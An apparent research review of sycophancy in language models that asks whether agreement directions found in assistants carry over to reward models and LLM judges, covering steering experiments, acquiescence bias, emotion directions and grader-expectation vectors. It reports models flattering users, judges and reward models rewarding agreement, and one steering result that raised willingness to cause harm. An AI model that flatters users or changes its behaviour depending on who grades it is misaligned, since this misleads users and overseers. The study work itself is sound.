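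Two controls would make the experiment more informative. The first would remove the agreement direction when no user has made a suggestion and test whether the reward model still ranks answers correctly. Fein and colleagues ran a similar general check on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, for directions such as length and uncertainty, but not for agreement. The second would remove a direction for an unrelated property. A random direction is a weak control for removal because, in 4,096 dimensions, it holds on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing.

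A rubric avoids some of this difficulty by scoring agreement separately. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward as a weighted sum of named behaviours, and fits the weights to preferences that Google's Gemma expressed when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Changing that weight to a penalty made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The results show that an evaluator can reward agreement despite contrary instructions. They don't show which activations are responsible, because the method edits a named criterion rather than an internal direction.

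### Would an assistant's direction still work in a reward model?

Fein and colleagues took their agreement direction from reward models and tested it in the same models. They measured reward for agreement, not for deference. A test of whether the two roles share representations would need a direction taken from an assistant.

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further, and the reward model keeps some of the original model's tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour systematically different values, and traced the differences to the probabilities the original models assign to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. This makes it plausible that a reward model also inherits some of an assistant's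 tendency to agree, but the study didn't test sycophancy directions.

Layer-by-layer evidence for shared representations is mixed. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B to reward models from the same family. The autoencoders reproduced the reward models' activations well in layers 0 to 9. After layer 9, the errors grew by orders of magnitude, and rewards calculated from the reproduced activations became erratic. The researchers suggest that reward-model training changed the later layers more.

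Reward models often prefer answers with headings and bullet points even when the content is worse, and the features that respond to such formatting are mostly in layers 1 to 3. Switching off ten formatting features learned from a base model raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons in a reward-model benchmark by an average of 7.3 points across six models. Base-model features can therefore correct a bias in a reward model, at least when the bias depends on early layers.

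Sycophancy seems to arise in later layers. Yang and colleagues steered assistants at layers 12 to 15, and Wang and colleagues found that the user's opinion took over at around layers 16 to 19 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a reward model built on Llama, the base model's features no longer fit at those layers. This is only weak evidence against an assistant's sycophancy direction transferring unchanged, because a sparse autoencoder has to reproduce the whole activation and can fail badly even if one particular direction has survived. The comparison also needs a baseline from an ordinary assistant of the same family, since training as an assistant may change the later layers too.

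AllenAI-Llama-8B would suit a direct test because its developers built it on the assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fein and colleagues' example texts are already conversations between a user and an assistant, so researchers could run them through both models, extract an agreement direction from each at every layer, and compare the directions. They could then remove the assistant's direction from the reward model and see whether agreement with wrong suggestions falls as much as when they remove the reward model's own direction. Removing it only at the last layer would be a poor test, because that layer's output is used to predict the next word in one model and to compute a reward in the other.

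### Steered answers for an unsteered judge

*But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) introduced Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives (JUSSA) to help judges notice subtle flattery and manipulation. The method steers the model that writes the answers and gives the judge the steered answer for comparison. It does not change the judge's own activations.

The answering model was the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B. For the sycophancy test, it commented on 300 short poems, once when the user asked for an objective answer and once when the user said "I really like the poem". The researchers then optimised a vector on a single example so that it made an honest reply more likely despite a prompt that encouraged dishonesty, and added it at layer 10. The judge scored how sycophantic the original and steered comments were, with the two presented side by side.

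The next table shows the probability that a judge gives a higher sycophancy score to a randomly chosen comment for a user who likes the poem than to a randomly chosen objective comment.

| Judge | Comment alone | With steered alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.709 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.957 | 0.907 |

On the poems, the alternative helped the weaker judge, GPT-4.1 nano, and hurt the stronger one, GPT-4.1. The pattern reversed on a separate set of manipulative replies, where GPT-4.1 improved from 0.846 to 0.911 and GPT-4.1 nano fell from 0.813 to 0.730. Eshuijs and colleagues explain both results by saying a judge benefits if it is capable enough to use the comparison and still has room to improve. GPT-4.1 had little room to improve on the poems, where the flattery was obvious.

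They support this by splitting the pairs of comments according to whether the judge had ranked them correctly without help. On the poems, GPT-4.1 nano improved from 0.491 to 0.818 on the pairs it had ranked wrongly and fell from 0.952 to 0.890 on the others. Chance would produce some of this pattern. If a judge's scores are noisy, scoring the same comments again tends to improve results on the pairs it happened to get wrong and worsen them on the pairs it happened to get right. Nano's overall gain doesn't depend on this split, so it is the more reliable result.

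JUSSA shows that steering an assistant can produce text that helps a judge recognise sycophancy. It provides no evidence about whether the judge has a sycophancy direction of its own, since a more candid comment written by a person could help in the same way. The judge's task also differs from those in the cross-role test, because the judge has to detect sycophancy in someone else's reply instead of resisting an opinion about the answer it grades. To turn this into a cross-role test, researchers would have to add the honesty vector to Gemma-2-2B while Gemma graded the comments. They couldn't add it to the experiment's judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because their weights aren't public.

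## Other explanations: positive tone, yes-saying and the character of a judge

Suppose that, in the full cross-role test, a direction taken from conversation makes a model both agree with users and give higher marks. A shared representation of deference would explain this, but so would a direction that makes the model more cheerful, more likely to say "yes", or gentler in character, none of which involves deferring to anyone's opinion. There is some evidence for each alternative, mostly from one role at a time.

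### Positive emotion in conversation

Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked internal directions for happiness and love to sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model harsher. Investigators later tested which aspect of positive emotion has this effect in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, again with the models acting as assistants. They generated 600 short stories for each of 21 emotions and averaged the models' activations over each set. They combined happy, loving and proud into a positive direction, and approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into a compliance direction. Then they steered each model at layer 40 while it answered 100 prompts containing delusions, pseudoscience, bad business ideas and faulty code.

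Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards positive emotion raised both rates, and steering towards compliance raised them to about 80% and 62%. The compliance effect seems to come from an overlap with positive emotion rather than from a wish to please. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma, and when the experimenters removed the positive-emotion component from the compliance direction, steering along the remainder lowered sycophancy. Steering towards positive emotion with the compliance component removed still raised it.

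The fall in Qwen was small, from about 20% to 18%, so it is safer to say only that compliance without positive emotion doesn't raise sycophancy. The two results are also not fully independent. If the positive-emotion direction is p = (1, 0) and the compliance direction is c = (0.74, 0.67), then removing p from c leaves (0, 1) and removing c from p leaves (0.67, −0.74), with both rescaled to length 1. These remainders have a cosine of −0.74, so pushing along one largely means pushing against the other, and if one raises sycophancy, the other will tend to lower it.

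When the experimenters steered along the compliance remainder, replies stayed warm but sycophancy didn't rise, so a friendly style alone doesn't make a reply sycophantic. Isley and colleagues similarly found that softening a finished answer with a separate tool hardly changed the answer's verdict. Any effect of the positive direction on sycophancy must therefore involve more than adding kind words.

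Training for warmth gives similar results. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 real conversations, with the replies rewritten to be warmer but keep the same content. On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points, so only about 4 of those points depend on the user's belief. If warmth had the same effect on a grader, most of its extra mistakes would not be deference.

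As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the damage. The researchers tested the models only as assistants.

Ibrahim and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found some of the largest effects when users were sad, lonely or distressed. Positive emotion could still be responsible, because a model may respond to a user's sadness with extra warmth. Measuring how far the model's activations lie along the positive direction while it answers sad users would test this.

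### Positive emotion in grading

Graders that Wu and Henriksson steered towards optimism tended to be lenient, as this account predicts. Other traits fit the account less well. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards hallucination raised its average grade by 0.142, though hallucination is not an especially warm trait, and steering Qwen3-32B towards humour made it harsher than any other setting did.

Changing the tone of a text can also change its rating. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven models rate actions from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). They added only a short phrase about the narrator's feelings. For example, the narrator bought a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". In the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, positive emotions raised the average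 rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed much less. On a second dataset, which pairs reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, adding an emotion reversed the models' ranking of the two in up to 20% of cases. Human annotators showed no such systematic shifts.

No reviewer gave an opinion in this experiment, but the narrator's feelings can imply one. Someone who is proud of an action presumably approves of it. Remorse helps to separate the explanations because it is a negative emotion and also implies that the narrator condemns the action. A judge that followed the tone would lower the rating for remorse, and so would a judge that deferred to the narrator. Remorse instead raised the rating, and relief lowered it. The models may be judging what the feeling reveals about the person, as people do when they forgive someone who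 is sorry.

Tone may matter less when an answer is simply right or wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, rewriting answers in an emotional tone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only 0.07 points out of 10.

To separate tone from deference, researchers could vary both in the note that a grader sees. One reviewer would be glad to report that a proof is right, another sorry to report that it is right, and two more glad or sorry to report that it is wrong. With S for the score the grader gives,

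deference = ½[S(glad, right) + S(sorry, right) − S(glad, wrong) − S(sorry, wrong)]

tone = ½[S(glad, right) + S(glad, wrong) − S(sorry, right) − S(sorry, wrong)]

If the four scores were 4.2, 3.8, 3.0 and 2.6, deference would be 1.2 points and tone 0.4. A shared sycophancy direction should change the deference figure, while a direction for positive emotion should raise all four scores or change the tone figure. Researchers could also remove p from a sycophancy direction taken from conversation and steer the grader with what remains. If the remainder still changed how closely the grader followed the notes, positive emotion would not explain the transfer. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since removing p may also remove part of the sycophancy.

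### Saying yes, saying no

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it using questions about legal texts. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The task was close to giving a yes-or-no verdict, although the models weren't grading anyone's answer.

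In English, switching from the neutral version to a plain yes-or-no question increased answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. The table gives counts for the 3,394 English questions, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

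| Model | Neutral: second option | "Is it…?": no | "Do you agree…?": yes | "Do you disagree…?": yes | Yes, last two versions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

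The "disagree" results don't support a general lean towards "no". Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the model chose the second option, "Void", in the neutral version. But answering "no" when asked whether you disagree that a clause is valid means you think it is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with the first option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times, far less often than its neutral answers imply. The same is true of the other four models.

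A consistent model would say yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the pair would be yes. Four of the five models were at 60% or above, which looks more like the human bias towards "yes", though they may also have read "disagree" as "agree". Option order may also explain the rise in "no" answers to the plain question, because the neutral version always named the first option first, and models may favour whatever comes first. The data are clear evidence that wording changes answers, but not that models have a general bias towards "no".

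Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 models as judges by asking them opposite questions. The models decided whether an answer was truthful and, separately, whether it was not truthful. They answered similar pairs of questions about whether text was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a response might help someone do harm. Averaged over the four tasks, the models contradicted themselves on between about 6% of items (GPT-5-mini) and 66% (Llama-3.2-1B).

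Hwang and colleagues also give each judge a score for leaning towards yes, which appears to be its share of yes answers minus 50 points. If so, the two published figures reveal how the contradictions divide:

contradictions = YY + NN

lean = ½(YY − NN)

YY is the share of items on which the judge said yes to both questions, and NN is the share on which it said no to both. The next table uses YY and NN, weighting each task by its number of items.

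| Judge | Contradictions | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 58.8% | 11.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.3% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Llama judges lean towards answering yes, and GPT judges lean slightly towards no. This matters because many of the sycophancy and judging directions come from Llama-3.1-8B, which answered yes to both questions on about one item in eight. A vector that strengthened this tendency would make the model agree with more users. It would also make the model appear to be a more lenient grader if the grading prompt asked whether the answer was correct.

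Asking the opposite question exposes the habit. Let L be the log-odds of answering yes:

yes-saying = ½[L("Is it correct?") + L("Is it wrong?")]

judgment = ½[L("Is it correct?") − L("Is it wrong?")]

Suppose a grader's log-odds of answering yes are 1 for "Is the answer correct?" and −1 for "Is the answer wrong?", and a vector adds 1.5 to both. The probability of yes rises from 73% to 92% on the first question, which looks like leniency, but it also rises from 27% to 62% on the second. Yes-saying, the average of the two log-odds, has risen from 0 to 1.5, while judgment, half the difference between them, is still 1. A sycophancy direction that made the grader's assessment of the answer more favorable would raise judgment.

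In *Beyond Consensus*, most judges rejected under a quarter of invalid feedback. Opposite questions could also show how much of this over-acceptance comes from a readiness to say yes. For numerical ratings, the equivalent is to reverse the scale so that 1 is the best score. A vector that only makes high numbers more likely would then make the grader rate everything as worse. Feldhus and colleagues' steering vectors, which pushed almost every rating towards 5, would be worth testing this way.

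The same precaution is useful in conversation, where Yang and colleagues' vector turned out to favour the word "Agree". *FramingQA* (2026) is a benchmark of questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics. Each question names either the right answer or a wrong one and appears in plain and negated forms, so a model gains nothing by always agreeing. *FramingQA* attributes framing errors to reasoning from a false premise in the question and distinguishes them from giving in to social pressure.

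### A vector for the character of a judge

*Playing Devil's Advocate* tested whether ready-made character vectors from a public library could reduce sycophancy in assistants. Each vector is the average of a model's activations while it plays a role, minus its activations as its normal self. The researchers added the vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, and for three roles that are more agreeable, to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They compared these vectors with one built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

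Each test question stated the user's philosophical opinion and offered two answers, one of which matched it. The researchers chose the strength of each vector using a separate set of questions that overlapped slightly with the test questions. The table gives the share of matching answers, calculated from the published baselines and changes, and the change in the average log-odds of the matching answer.

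| Steering | Gemma: rate | Gemma: log-odds | Qwen: rate | Qwen: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | – | 84% | – |
| Away from sycophancy | 50.8% | −0.88 | 63% | −1.97 |
| Towards Skeptic | 50.1% | −0.71 | 66% | −1.82 |
| Towards Devil's Advocate | 51.0% | −0.52 | 67% | −2.27 |
| Towards Judge | 50.4% | −0.56 | 80% | −1.70 |
| Peacekeeper | 61.5% | −0.05 | 84% | −0.71 |
| Collaborator | 61.4% | +0.05 | 82% | −0.03 |
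| Pacifist | 60.0% | +0.10 | broke down | broke down |
| Random directions | 62.7% | −0.15 | 82% | −0.76 |

The steering was towards Peacekeeper and Collaborator in Gemma but away from them in Qwen, so those rows are not comparable across the models.

Gemma could score near 50% without having become independent of the user's opinion, because it strongly prefers option A. Each question appears with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked A would score exactly 50%. The log-odds are more informative because the preference for a letter largely cancels out. With the Judge vector, Gemma's average lean towards the user's opinion fell from 1.01 to 0.45, so more than 40% of it remained.

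The evidence for the Judge vector is weaker in Qwen. It lowered the log-odds almost as much as the targeted vector did, but it lowered the rate by only about 4 points, compared with 21 for the targeted vector. Random directions also lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, and their effects varied so much that the Judge vector's effect was only about one standard deviation beyond that average, compared with nearly three in Gemma. On 16 true and false factual claims, Qwen gave the correct answer every time with the Skeptic and Judge vectors. This is some evidence that they don't simply make the model reject true statements, as Buchan's vector did, but the test is small.

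The cosine between each role vector and the targeted sycophancy vector was below 0.17 in absolute value, about the level found between unrelated concepts. In Gemma, the cosines for the critical roles were zero or positive, so these vectors reduced sycophancy even though they pointed, if anything, slightly towards it. The Judge vector was closer to Peacekeeper (cosine 0.65) than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate. The Peacekeeper vector hardly affected sycophancy, so much of what the Judge vector represents is probably unrelated to resisting users.

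If a character can change sycophancy without using the targeted direction, a vector that affects both conversation and grading might also work by changing the model's character. The experiment seems to test the cross-role link in reverse, by applying a vector taken from judging to conversation, but it does so only partly, because the Judge vector represents how the model writes when it plays a judge. An LLM judge that reads a rubric and prints "4" isn't playing a character, and may have quite different activations. Real LLM judges are also often lenient, whereas the character is presumably stern or impartial. Even a vector that captured grading perfectly would represent the task, not the influence of someone's opinion on the grade.

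Researchers could check the first of these gaps by giving a model the same proofs in conversation and in grading prompts, with no opinion in either. Subtracting the conversation activations from the grading activations would give a direction for grading, which they could compare with the Judge vector. They could also steer a grader with the Skeptic vector. If the grader became stricter but a reviewer's note still raised the log-odds of acceptance by as much as before, the steering would have changed the grader's leniency but not its deference.

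Prompts that assign a character suggest that the effect could be lopsided. Another paper titled *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 study of panels of judges, tested six models in strict and lenient grading roles. The strict role lowered average scores by 0.754 points on Korean essays and 0.613 on summaries, while the lenient role changed them by only +0.086 and −0.057. Perhaps the judges were already about as lenient as instructed. A vector for a gentle character might fail to raise grades for the same reason, so researchers should also steer in the opposite direction. The strict role had no statistically clear effect on how well the judges ranked the texts, as expected if only their leniency changed.

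### Who the model expects to grade its answer

Assistants may also behave differently depending on who they expect to evaluate them. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector for this expectation in Qwen3.6-27B, built from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said a script would check the model's answer and the other said a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the human grader increased sycophancy on three benchmarks, while steering towards the automated grader reduced it or left it unchanged. The researchers list this among their less certain results. Steering towards the automated grader also made the model less agreeable and, in some simulated scenarios, more willing to cause harm.

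The model here was being graded, so the experiment doesn't show how it would grade others, but it suggests that part of a conversation direction could represent the expectation that a person will read the reply. The words most associated with the human side of the vector included "thoughtful" and "warmly", so this explanation overlaps with positive tone.

The prompts also changed what the grader would reward, since the script checked for a correct answer and the human judged quality. A commenter on the post separated these two factors by testing all four combinations of a human or machine grader checking correctness or rating quality. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the direction for who grades and 0.76 with the direction for what they reward. Steering towards automated grading lowered an agreeableness score from 77 to 62. After the commenter removed the overlap between the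 two components, steering with each still lowered the score, to 68 for who grades and 70 for what they reward, while a random direction left it at 78. The commenter did not test sycophancy.

A grader's marks usually go to software, but sometimes a student reads them. Researchers could keep the answer and the reviewer's note the same and vary whether they tell the grader that its marks will go to the student, a teacher or a script. If a sycophancy direction raised marks only when the student would read them, it would reflect a tendency to please the reader. If it made the grader follow the reviewer's note more closely regardless of who would read the marks, it would reflect deference to the reviewer.
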